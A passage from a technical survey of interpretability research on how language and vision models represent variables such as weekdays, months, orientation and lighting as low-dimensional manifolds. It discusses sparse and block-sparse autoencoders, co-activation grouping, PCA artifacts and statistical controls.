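M is the largest share of the points that a narrow, straight band can contain. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

A circle passes both tests. Its coordinates depend on each other at every rotation, so S is high, and its best band, which lies along the inside edge, contains only about 22% of the points. Two features that never occur together and lie on perpendicular axes fail the mixture test, because a band along one axis contains at least half the points if the features are equally common. A round Gaussian cloud passes the mixture test, with only 8% of the points in its best band, but fails the other test because its coordinates are independent at every rotation, so S is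 zero.

However, these tests can't show that the points form a circle. If seven tight clusters lie at random positions in a plane, one coordinate is usually enough to tell which cluster a point belongs to, and thus its other coordinate, so S is high. A band through two clusters contains 29% of the points, the same share as for a regular heptagon. Seven separate directions, which count as reducible, could also look like this after PCA projects them onto a plane. Researchers still have to check whether the points form a loop with the days in order.

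### Three circles among a thousand groups

Engels and colleagues looked through about 500 of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. They then scored all 1,000 groups on two indices, averaging each over several pairs of principal components, and combined the indices in two ways.

| Circle in GPT-2 | Rank by S × (1 − M) | Rank by the alternative score |
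|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 9 | 8 |
| Years | 15 | 12 |
| Months | 28 | 105 |

The top 30 groups by the first score include all three circles, so the score is useful for deciding where to look. But most of the other groups near the top have no clear interpretation, and could be false positives or features that nobody has recognised yet. The ranking also depends on which score is used, since the months drop to 105th under the alternative score.

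The circles appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was the feature's intensity, which set the circles' radius, so the three components together resembled a cone. This fits Olah's condition that intensity scales the whole shape.

In Mistral, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 groups and found only the weekday and month circles. The word "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January. Nothing in the search put these words there, so their positions make the circles more convincing.

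Five circles from about 2,500 inspected groups is a low yield. Engels and colleagues suggest several explanations: they may have failed to interpret some groups, most such features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few to find.

### Grouping latents by when they are active

Bhalla and colleagues think that decoder similarity is the wrong criterion for grouping latents. If a few latents capture a manifold's subspace, their directions may be almost perpendicular. If latents instead tile the manifold, those at opposite ends may point in quite different directions. But the latents of one manifold do share a pattern of activity. They are active together, or one takes over from another as the value changes.

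Simply counting how often two latents are active together has drawbacks. A latent for Monday and one for office meetings may often be active in the same emails without sharing a curve, and a latent that is active almost everywhere will coincide with everything. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and model the probability of a whole pattern of activity as

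p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The field hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ describes its direct relationship with latent j. The coupling is zero exactly when the two latents are independent once the states of all the others are known. If a latent for emails fully explains why the Monday and meeting latents coincide, the coupling between those two is zero. If the SAE has no such latent, the spurious coupling remains.

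Calculating p(s) exactly requires a sum over every possible pattern, which is impossible for thousands of latents. The researchers instead choose the couplings that best predict each latent from the others, using

P(sᵢ = 1, given the others) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ))).

The researchers set the regularization strength using a selection criterion that penalizes extra couplings. They then use the Louvain community detection algorithm to find groups of latents that are strongly coupled to each other and weakly coupled to the rest. This step ignores the signs of the couplings, because exclusion can be as informative as cooperation. Finally, they apply PCA to the latent values in each group and look for a sharp drop in explained variance after the first few components, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

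The signs then indicate how the SAE represents the manifold:

- **Mostly positive couplings** suggest subspace capture, because the latents are active together.
- **Mostly negative couplings** suggest shattering, because the latents exclude one another.
- **Mixed couplings** suggest dilution. Latents that cover the same stretch are active together, while those on distant stretches exclude one another.

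Bhalla and colleagues average the coupling signs, which gives a number between −1 and 1, and compare the group's size with the embedding dimension. This scheme can misclassify a circle coded compactly by two pairs of opposite latents as diluted. Each latent excludes its opposite but is often active with the other two, so two of the six couplings are negative and four are positive. The average is therefore 0.33, and the group has four latents for an embedding dimension of two.

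### Where the co-activation method could fail

The PCA step suits diluted codes but could reject a perfectly shattered circle. If twelve latents tile a circle and only one is active at a time, the latent values vary equally in eleven dimensions, so explained variance doesn't drop after the first few components. If the same twelve latents form a diluted code, with about six active at once, the first two components explain 84% of the variance. Applying PCA to the decoded vectors instead of the latent values would avoid rejecting shattered circles.

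Latents can also exclude one another without forming a curve. A latent for French and one for German are seldom active at the same token, and a dozen such latents would have the same on–off pattern as twelve latents that tile a circle. Telling these cases apart requires the decoder directions, which the method does not otherwise use.

Negative couplings also take a lot of data to detect. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active per token, a typical latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens. In a sample of a million tokens, two independent latents would be active together about four times on average, and about 2% of independent pairs would never be active together. There are 537 million pairs, so millions of independent pairs would look mutually exclusive in a sample of that size. With ten million tokens, the expected number of coincidences per pair rises to 38, so finding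 none is much stronger evidence of a negative coupling.

Diluted codes are the most general difficulty. Bhalla and colleagues note that a diluted code's mixed signs don't produce well-defined communities, and they place current SAEs mostly in that category. They describe grouping latents after training as a workaround. Other researchers build the groups into the autoencoder during training.

### Nine latents and five measures

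Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether two latents belong together: decoder cosine similarity, conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active when the other is), the correlation between activation values, pointwise mutual information (how much more often two latents are active together than by chance), and Ising couplings. They chose the three most important latents for each of three manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B (colours, weekdays and temperature). A good measure should give high values within each trio and low values between trios.

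Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the trios most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation did not separate them. The comparison covers only nine latents and 36 pairs, and nine of those pairs are within a trio. It also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model, because conditional co-activation is much simpler and did about as well. Conditional co-activation works only if latents in a trio are often active together, so its success is further evidence that these latents overlap.

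The choice of latents probably put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. Bhalla and colleagues may have chosen the trios as in their tests of subspace capture, where each new latent had to explain what the earlier ones had left over. This would have favoured latents with dissimilar directions. The search by Engels and colleagues needs only neighbouring latents to be similar, but a trio leaves out most of the neighbours. This may explain why decoder similarity found weekdays in Mistral and GPT-2 but failed here.

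The task is also easy for measures based on activity, because the three variables (a hexadecimal colour code, a weekday and a temperature) rarely appear at the same token. A harder test would use variables that often occur together, such as the month and the temperature.

The main search applied the Ising method to a BatchTopK SAE for layer 19 and recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. The examples of recovered manifolds don't include weekdays, one of the three variables in the comparison. Another group formed a manifold that Bhalla and colleagues hadn't known about, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

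A search without labels is worthwhile because it can find manifolds like this one, which few people would have thought to write prompts for. But the evidence for this manifold is a plot and an interpretation of the texts along it. Bhalla and colleagues don't say how many groups the method produced or how many they examined, and they didn't steer the model along the new manifold.

Once the latents in a group are known, their decoder directions can be used to plot the group's shape. For weekdays and colours, projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by three decoder directions showed the shape more clearly than decoding the latents' values or using those values as coordinates. The directions can therefore span the right subspace even when the latent values distort the curve.

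### Starting from labelled values

If the variable is known, researchers don't have to go through an SAE at all. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start with a guess about the shape and test how well the activations fit it. Ordinary multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map. The supervised version instead looks for a linear projection W of the activations that gives the distances the researcher expects. It minimises

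Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

summed over pairs of prompts, where xᵢ is an activation and yᵢ its label. The function d defines the shape. If δ is the difference between two dates as a fraction of a year, d = δ gives a line and d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) gives a circle. For clusters, d is 0 for equal labels and 1 otherwise. The researchers tried seven shapes, including semicircles and logarithmic lines.

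They then measured the fit on prompts that they hadn't used to find the projection. The score is called stress, and it is zero for a perfect fit:

stress = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

The prompts described three people and asked a question about time, such as who took a bus first. The researchers tested small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and two larger Llama models, with these results for the three small instruction-tuned models:

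| Variable | Best shape |
|---|---|
| Date | Circle |
| Date, when the question is about seasons | Clusters |
| Time of day | Circle in two models, semicircle in Gemma |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle |
| Duration | Logarithmic line |
| How often an event repeats | Logarithmic line |

The prompts gave the same information about dates, but at the last token, where the model computes its answer, the shape was a circle or clusters depending on the question. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map, a cylinder or a shape based on distances over the Earth's surface.

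The scores for different shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to choose the best shape. They suggest that a model may hold several shapes at once. A single curve that bends through many dimensions would also produce close scores, because different projections of it can resemble a circle, an arch or a line. The logarithmic lines need particular caution because the durations in the prompts were themselves spaced logarithmically, which the researchers say could have caused the effect.

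A clean shape doesn't guarantee that the model answers well. Among the Llama models, lower stress went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.51). But Qwen2.5 3B had a cleaner date circle than Llama 3.2 3B and answered 36% of the date questions correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three names, while Llama answered 81% correctly.

Linear field probing makes no assumption about the shape. An ordinary linear probe learns one direction w and reads one number, w·x, from an activation x. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) give each value t of a variable its own direction w(t). Computing w(t)·x for every t gives a function of t, such as the probability the model assigns to each day of the week. The directions trace their own curve or surface in activation space, and Yocum and colleagues prove that its geometry fully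 determines which functions the activations can represent linearly.

For example, if the directions w(t) lie on a circle, every such function is a single wave with one peak. An activation halfway between Monday's and Thursday's would give a peak between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the circle can't represent "either Monday or Thursday, but not the days between". A curve that bends through more dimensions could give a function with two peaks.

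Sarfati and colleagues applied field probes to the lists of random numbers they had used for steering. They trained probes at every layer to distinguish nine means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. The probes separated the means, their directions changed smoothly from one mean to the next, and interpolated directions worked for the means in between. A related LessWrong post, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1*, adds a fourth criterion, that a probe should transfer only to nearby values. These checks support a continuous code for the mean, but the smoothly changing probe directions don't reveal much about its shape, because nearby means produce similar activations in any smooth code.

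Labels can also uncover curves that PCA misses. Engels and colleagues looked for a representation of the answer to weekday problems at the final token in Mistral and saw no circle in the leading principal components. They then fitted a regression to predict the activations from the starting day and the interval separately, and subtracted its predictions. PCA on what remained at layer 25 showed a clear circle for the answer. It had not been visible before because the starting day and the interval accounted for more of the variance.

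### Arches and waves that PCA creates

PCA can also produce shapes that are weak evidence of how a model stores a variable. Suppose a model's activation took one random step from each year to the next. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these steps would be nearly perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between two years would be roughly proportional to the number of years between them. The path would have no period and no overall bend.

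PCA nevertheless turns this path into neat waves. The first component is half a cosine wave, which changes steadily from the first year to the last. The second is a full wave, which turns back in the middle, and the third has one and a half waves. For a long series, component k explains a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance, or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. Plotting the first two components against each other gives a smooth arch. Ecologists call this the horseshoe effect, because it appears when they arrange sites along a gradient such as soil moisture. The "phantom oscillations" in *From Neurons to Neutrons* are a similar artifact.

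The arch correctly shows that nearby years are more similar than distant ones, but neither its bend nor the frequency of its waves is evidence of something special about the model. The same caution applies to GPT-2's curve for the years of the twentieth century, which looks partly circular in some plots.

For the same reason, a high share of variance in a few components is weak evidence of a curve. Six components explain 95% of the variance for the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but six also explain 91% of the variance in a long random walk. The evidence that Haiku uses a curve comes mainly from interventions and from the matching rotations in its attention heads.

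A simple test for these waves is to change the range of values. If PCA fits its waves to the range, the second component should turn back near 1950 for the years 1900 to 1999, but near 1925 for 1900 to 1949. A real ten-year period would be the same in both ranges. The helix for years in Llama 3.1 8B is hard to explain as a random walk if it turns once a decade, because in a random walk over 199 years, a ten-year wave would be about the 40th component and explain only 0.04% of the variance. Digits shared between years could still explain the helix.

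For cyclic variables, researchers can compare the distance between the last and first values with the distances between other consecutive values. If the days of the week form a perfect circle, Sunday is as far from Monday as any other day is from the next. In a random walk with seven points, one for each day, the distance from Sunday to Monday would be about 3.5 times the longest step in the plot.

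Seven points can also fall in the right order by chance. Randomly placed points would appear in weekday order, in one direction or the other, about once in 360 attempts. If a researcher tried 100 independent combinations of layer and plane, at least one would have the right order about 24% of the time. For the twelve months, the chance for a single plot is much lower, about one in 20 million.

### Controls for a suspected curve

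Fitting a circle to labelled points makes chance matches even more likely. One such method averages the activations for each weekday, reduces the seven averages to five components, and fits a linear map from those components to a circle. Even if the days are placed on the circle in random order, the map explains five-sixths (83%) of the variance in their positions on average, because the seven averages vary in only six dimensions and the map uses five of them. The figure is 45% for the twelve months with five components, and 33% for weekdays with two.

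The plane that Engels and colleagues found using SAE latents is therefore better evidence than a circle fitted to five components. They found it in general text without using weekday labels, and the weekdays in separate arithmetic prompts also formed a circle in it. Intervening in that plane changed the model's answers. They also tested their scores on artificial shapes and compared the circles with the other groups in GPT-2. A further control would be to score random groups of latents of the same size.

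Tiblias and colleagues used the widest range of statistical controls. They measured stress on held-out prompts, repeated tenfold cross-validation five times, and tested whether the best shape fit significantly better than the others. The fit was much worse with randomised labels. Adding noise to the projected subspace lowered accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This supports the claim that the model uses the subspace, though noise there would lower accuracy whatever shape the points formed.

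Testing a fitted curve on held-out prompts is not enough when the variable has few values. If a model stored twelve months along twelve separate directions, a projection could arrange them in a circle in any order, and new prompts about the same months would fit just as well. A stricter test holds out whole values, for example by fitting the circle to eleven months and predicting the position of the twelfth. Another test fits a circle to the months in a scrambled order that stays the same in every prompt. If that circle fits as well as the one in calendar order, the fit is not evidence that the model represents the order of the months.

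The Ising method needs a different control. Researchers could shift each latent's activity by a random number of tokens, which would preserve how often it is active but break its relationship with the other latents. Any groups the method still found would help estimate its false positives. Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on artificial manifolds with known answers, but reported no such control for Llama.

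## Autoencoders whose basic unit is a block of directions

A block-sparse autoencoder groups its latents from the start, rather than after training as Bhalla and colleagues do. Its decoder directions come in blocks of a fixed size, and it switches each block on or off as a whole, so the weekday circle could occupy a single block of two directions.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) proposed three such designs, which they call block-sparse featurizers, and tested them on image models. The idea is much older than SAEs. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006, selects or drops whole groups of variables in a regression. Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000, learns small subspaces instead of the single filters that sparse coding learns.

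### Paying for blocks instead of coordinates

Let the matrix D_g hold the b decoder directions of block g, one per row, and let z_g be the list of b numbers that says how much of each direction to use. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of D_gᵀz_g over all blocks, and the ideal code minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

An active block costs λ wherever its point lies, so the penalty decides which features are present and leaves their values alone.

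Fel and colleagues derive this from the additive mixture of manifolds, with the added assumption that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions. Suppose each block is active with probability π, and that the point of an active block is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. An inactive block then contributes log(1 − π) to the log-probability of a code, and an active one contributes log(π/V). If the activation also contains Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable code is the one that minimises the expression above with

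λ = σ² log((1 − π)V/π).

Activating a rare feature therefore incurs a larger penalty. Activating a larger block usually does too, because the volume of a b-dimensional ball grows as the bth power of its radius.

### Three designs

Finding the exact minimum would mean searching through combinations of thousands of blocks, so the three designs approximate it in a single pass. Each computes a list of b numbers, u_g, for every block and then selects which blocks stay active.

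- **Vanilla.** The encoder has its own weights, u_g = W_g x + a_g. The k blocks with the largest norm ‖u_g‖ keep their values (z_g = u_g), and all others become zero.
- **Grassmannian.** The directions within a block are perpendicular and have length one, and the encoder reuses them, u_g = γD_g x, where γ is one learned scale for the whole autoencoder. The selection works as in the Vanilla design.
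- **Group Lasso.** The encoder is the same as in the Vanilla design, but each block has a learned threshold θ_g, and z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖u_g‖, 0) × u_g. Training adds a penalty on the sum of the block norms.

The formula for the Group Lasso design is called a block soft-threshold. Suppose a block has two directions and a threshold of 2. If u = (3, 4), its norm is 5, so u is multiplied by 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 and the block's code is (1.8, 2.4). This reduces the norm from 5 to 3 but keeps the angle at 53°. If u = (0.9, 1.2), its norm is 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the block's code is (0, 0). Subtracting 2 from each coordinate separately would instead turn (3, 4) into (1, 2) and move the angle to 63°. On a weekday circle, that 10° shift is an error of about a fifth of a day.

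All three designs measure a block only by its norm, so the choice of axes inside it has no effect. For example, turning the axes by 45° changes the coordinates (3, 4) to about (4.95, 0.71). The norm stays at 5, whereas an L1 penalty would fall from 7 to 5.66 and so favour some axes over others. The autoencoder therefore learns the subspace, and the particular directions spanning it have no special meaning.

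For the same reason, the designs don't apply a ReLU to the coordinates. Non-negative coordinates would confine a block to the cone between its directions, just as they confine a pair of ordinary latents to a wedge. If the b directions are perpendicular, the cone fills 1/2ᵇ of the subspace, or an eighth for three directions. A circle centred on the origin would then be split across several blocks, which is what blocks are meant to prevent.

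### A test with known manifolds

Fel and colleagues built artificial activations much as Bhalla and colleagues had, but packed the features more tightly, placing 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, so their subspaces had almost 240 dimensions in total. Each activation was the sum of points from four features.

For each feature, the researchers picked the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present. They then measured how much of the variance in the feature's true contribution that block alone reconstructed. They ran the same test on SMixAE and MFA, two other methods with multi-dimensional units. MFA treats each activation as coming from one local region, which doesn't suit activations that are sums of four features.

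| Method | Mean R² |
|---|---|
| Oracle that is told the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three block designs | 0.93–0.97 |
| MFA, with its subspaces added together | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, with signed values and selection by block norm | 0.85 |
| SMixAE as published | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| MFA as published | 0.38 |

A single direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle, so comparing one latent with a whole block would be unfair. Fel and colleagues therefore give the SAE as many latents for each feature as the feature has embedding dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a helix. Their TopK SAE is the Vanilla design with b = 1. It keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so it could capture a centred circle with two latents, which an ordinary TopK SAE can't do.

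Even so, the score only measures whether a few latents are enough. Suppose six signed latents shatter a circle evenly, with one active at a time. The best two score about 0.33, but all six score 0.98. The SAE still represents the circle, and the practical question is how well researchers can recombine the latents to recover it.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* answers that on almost the same artificial data. A Grassmannian autoencoder scored 0.77, while the separate latents of an SAE with the same number of parameters scored 0.36. Grouping the SAE's latents by their activity after training raised its score to 0.60 or 0.65, depending on the grouping method, which closes up to 70% of the gap. When some features tended to occur together, the Grassmannian autoencoder again scored 0.77, but the grouped SAE fell to 0.41 or 0.59 because the grouping methods mistake features that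 share a context for parts of one feature. So blocks still do better than a well-grouped SAE, but by much less than the gap in the table, and their advantage is largest for correlated features.

The block autoencoder's 0.77 is also well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report. They chose the best settings for each method from a range. For the Vanilla design, these included four active blocks, the exact number of features in each activation, which nobody knows for a real network.

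### Split features and merged features

Blocks can also fragment features. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, some features were split between two blocks with nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each block covered part of the feature's shape. This happened even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. With eight active blocks for four features, every feature was split.

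Tracking the pairs through training suggested that splitting happens because both blocks begin to learn the feature at about the same time. Each then improves on the examples where it is active, so the two become more different. Once they have divided the feature between them, neither is redundant, so training does not remove either one. A modified selection rule lets only one of two overlapping blocks be active at a time, and the block selected more often eventually represents the whole feature. On the correlated data, this rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. Splitting is harder to spot without known features to check against. In block autoencoders for two image models, DINOv3 and CLIP, most of the features tested were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

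A fixed block size causes the opposite problem. A block of three directions is larger than a one-dimensional feature needs, and some blocks combined up to three unrelated linear features. Mixing blocks of one, two and three directions didn't fix this, because training didn't sort the features into blocks of the right size. Larger blocks have larger norms on average, so they were selected too often. When the norms were divided by the square root of the block size, the one-dimensional blocks were selected too often instead. The correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but training never reached it because moving a feature from one block to another temporarily raises the loss.

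A block is also a flat subspace. A circle, a disc or a handful of separate clusters could each lie in the same two-dimensional block, so finding the block doesn't show which shape the points form. Researchers still have to plot the points, fit a curve and find out what the positions mean, as they do for a group of SAE latents. Fel and colleagues use a block's norm to measure the strength of the feature and a PCA of the block's contributions to find the position.

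That reading works well for a circle centred on the origin, where every value has the same norm, but it is less reliable for other shapes. If temperatures lie along a segment centred on the origin, a medium temperature has a norm near zero, so the block may switch off as it would if the text mentioned no temperature.

### Counting bits

On real activations there is no true contribution to compare with, and reconstruction error can't settle the matter, because it falls whenever blocks get larger. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, meaning the number of bits needed to transmit an activation with a given accuracy. For an autoencoder with G blocks, of which k are active, the total is

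log₂(number of ways to choose k of G blocks) + bits for the coordinates + bits for the remaining error + the dictionary's share.

Encoding a coordinate whose variance is 16 times the permitted error takes ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. The bits needed to describe the dictionary are spread over all the activations encoded with it.

The saving comes mainly from using fewer bits to specify which units are active. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, an SAE with the same number of directions and the same number active needs 497 bits to specify 48 of 24,576 latents. The 497-bit figure assumes that every combination of latents is equally likely. If the latents always appeared in the same groups of three, encoding the groups instead could save most of the difference.

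The network was DINOv3, an image model from Meta that learns without labels. To decide how much error to permit, the researchers rounded its activations more and more coarsely and measured the effect on three tasks. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the R² of the rounded activations fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. At an R² of 0.8, the Grassmannian design took fewer bits than an SAE for every dictionary size and number of active blocks. Its descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block.

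These curves compare autoencoders with equal numbers of blocks, so one with b = 3 has three times as many directions and active numbers as the SAE it is compared with. The bit count includes both, but an SAE of matching size would have been a stronger competitor. The result also depends on the autoencoder's design. For the Vanilla autoencoder, the best block size was between one and three, and a block size of one is just an SAE. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and trust only the general direction of the effect.

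They also measured how many dimensions the blocks use. Stable rank divides the total variance of a block's code by the variance along its strongest direction, so it is 1 for a single direction and 2 for a circle. The average stable rank settled between two and four even when each block had 16 directions available, so they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are typically two- to four-dimensional, in the sense of embedding dimension.

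The estimate of how many dimensions a block uses depends on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. By effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances, the 16-dimensional Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten dimensions. A block that has merged three plain directions would also look three-dimensional, and the estimate would be too low for a block that holds half of a split feature.

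### The curve behind the curve detectors

The orientation of a curved line is a known variable in the image classifier InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues described the network's curve-detecting neurons in 2020. In 2024, Gorton trained SAEs on the network and found latents that filled most of the gaps between the neurons' ranges of orientation. Each neuron or latent covers a narrow part of the full 360°.

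Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian autoencoder with 16 directions per block and found one block that stayed active for curves at every orientation. They fed the network artificial curves at each angle θ and split the block's contribution into waves, like those that make up the curve for months. The wave with one cycle per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, the one with two cycles for 18% and the one with three for 12%.

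The two-cycle wave has the same value at θ and θ + 180°, so it encodes a curve's tilt but not which way it bulges. Fel and colleagues connect this to earlier observations that some curve-detecting neurons' responses repeat every 180° rather than every 360°. They think these neurons read from the two-cycle wave.

Any closed curve can be written as a sum of waves, so the researchers checked that the faster ones weren't noise. They fed the block an artificial signal made of only the one-cycle wave and random noise, with as much variance outside that wave as the real signal had. Each faster wave then carried about 0.04% of the variance. The network's response contained even more of the two- and three-cycle waves before it passed through the block than after. The orientation curve in InceptionV1 therefore ripples, like the character count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test doesn't show that later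 layers use the two-cycle wave for a separate purpose, because that wave would appear in any code that separates nearby orientations more sharply than a plain circle does.

Fel and colleagues call the large number of SAE latents an artifact of the method rather than a property of the network. This is convincing for the latents but less so for InceptionV1's neurons, which are part of the network itself and also respond to different orientations. The block shows that the neurons' joint activity forms one curve, but their tiling of the orientations is just as much a property of the network.

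Stable rank can understate how many dimensions a curve uses. In the same curve, the first three waves take up six dimensions, two each. If each wave's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions, the strongest direction has 29.5% of the total variance, so the stable rank is only 3.4. A block limited to three directions would have lost much of this curve.

### Light, shadow and pretzels

Researchers can vary lighting directly, unlike most concepts in an image model. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional objects, including a bunny, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around and above them. They searched a DINOv3 autoencoder with three directions per block for blocks that varied with the light. One block followed the amount of sunlight that reached the object and another followed the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve objects.

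The strongest part of this result is its independence from the object. The case for a manifold is weaker, because the block's norm, which matched the sunlight, is a single number. One SAE latent could in principle track brightness just as well. Fel and colleagues say an SAE would break lighting into many directions, but they don't report testing one on the same scenes. The block's internal coordinates did order the patches of each image by how brightly they were lit.

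Blocks also did better than SAE latents on ordinary photographs. With 64 active units, maps of where a concept appears in an image were about five times smoother for blocks of four directions than for single latents. The best block for an ImageNet class also detected it better than the best latent did. But the researchers fitted a direction inside each block to the class labels, which isn't possible with a single latent.

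The last experiment used the text-to-image model SDXL. The researchers asked it for a pretzel and fixed the contribution of a "pretzel" block at different values during four steps of image generation. The pretzel's appearance changed with the position in the block. In a follow-up with blocks for hats, men and coffee, they laid a flexible grid over the points that each block had produced on real data and generated one image for each place on the grid. Neighbouring places gave similar images, although the axes of the grid had no clear meaning.

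The only evidence is example images, which show that position within a block affects the image. Fel and colleagues do not score image quality or compare the results with a straight path or with SAE latents, so the experiment does not show that blocks steer better than either.

### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language less well than vision, because features of text may be hierarchical or extend over time. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) tested blocks directly on language models in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, training a design called SASA on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. SASA resembles the Vanilla design but adds a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions within each block.

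Their theory supports the use of blocks when latents are scarce. If a feature fills d dimensions and only k latents may be active for it, with k below d, then the number of latents needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k).

For a three-dimensional feature with one latent active at a time, halving the error takes at least about four times as many latents. Once k reaches d, d latents are enough. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that an L1 penalty still rewards extra directions in that case, and that the best SASA solution puts the whole feature in one block. The last proof assumes that only one feature is present and that its points cover a sphere evenly.

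One experiment on GPT-2 compared an autoencoder that had 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active at a time, to three kinds of SAE that had the same total number of directions and the same number of active coefficients.

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features | 8.7% | 21.4% |
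| Mean absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Label score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The concept families were sets such as weekdays, countries and colours. For the accuracy test, the researchers chose the block that best detected a family, or up to six latents, and trained a classifier to identify from their values which member the text mentioned. The block's advantage would be expected if it stores the whole family and the SAE spreads the members over more than six latents. The family absorption score is a less fair comparison, since it treats a block of six directions as one unit and compares it with single latents. The training also differed slightly, because only SASA received normalised activations.

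The label score may be lower because a block that covers many values is active in more varied texts, which makes it harder to describe in a sentence. The loss of prediction quality is 1.3% instead of 0.3%, which is small in absolute terms but about four times as large.

In Mistral, the months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside a single block. A GPT-2 block responded to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Engels and colleagues had found separate circles for weekdays, months and years in the same layer of GPT-2, so this block seems to have merged several time-related features. In a test on artificial data, blocks matched to one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.1, and the penalty on unneeded dimensions lowered it only to 4.2. The number of dimensions a block uses is therefore a poor guide to the number its feature needs.

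In Mistral, removing the month block's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9% where the model was about to name one. Adding a vector from that subspace to other prompts raised it from 5.6% to 78.7%, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. These interventions changed how likely the model was to name any month, but they didn't move the activation around the ring to turn one month into another, so they don't test the block's internal geometry.

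*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compared blocks with latents by training both on MolmoAct2, a robot model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot had to pick up one of two objects, and the researchers looked for the smallest set of blocks or latents they could edit to send its arm to the other one. They then edited each set in new scenes and scored it by how much of the effect of replacing the full activations this reproduced.

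| Place of the edit | Blocks of three: units, effect | SAE latents: units, effect |
|---|---|---|
| Object's name, layer 3 | 2.2, 84% | 3.5, 82% |
| Image, layer 7 | 20.4, 85% | 36.3, 97% |
| Just before the action, layer 23 | 1.0, 99.7% | 1.0, 98% |

The edits needed fewer blocks than latents at two of the three places, but each block contains three numbers. In total, the edits changed about 6, 61 and 3 numbers with blocks and 4, 36 and 1 with latents. The SAE was also clearly more effective at layer 7. The best single block usually predicted the robot's position and progress more accurately than the best single latent, but that comparison also gives the block three numbers and the latent only one.

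## Quadratic latents and mixtures of local models

Bilinear autoencoders compute one value per latent from squared projections, so a single latent can respond to a whole circle without blocks of a fixed size. Mixture methods divide activation space into regions and give each region its own centre and local coordinates.

### Squared projections

An ordinary latent measures w·x, how far the activation x points in a direction w. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) builds latents from squares of such numbers. Dooms and Gauderis published an earlier paper on the idea in 2025.

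The possible shapes are easy to see in two dimensions. Let the activation have coordinates x₁ and x₂, and count a latent as active when its value z is above 1.

- **One square, z = x₁².** The latent is active when x₁ is above 1 or below −1. Its boundary is a pair of parallel lines, and the strip between them is called a slab.
- **A sum, z = x₁² + 4x₂².** The boundary is an ellipse that reaches 1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second.
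- **A difference, z = x₁² − x₂².** The boundary is a hyperbola. The latent is active where x₁ is large and x₂ is comparatively small.

Dooms and colleagues describe the difference as a detector for the first direction without the second, and the sum as a detector for both together. But the sum doesn't require both, since it equals 4 at the point (2, 0), where the second projection is zero.

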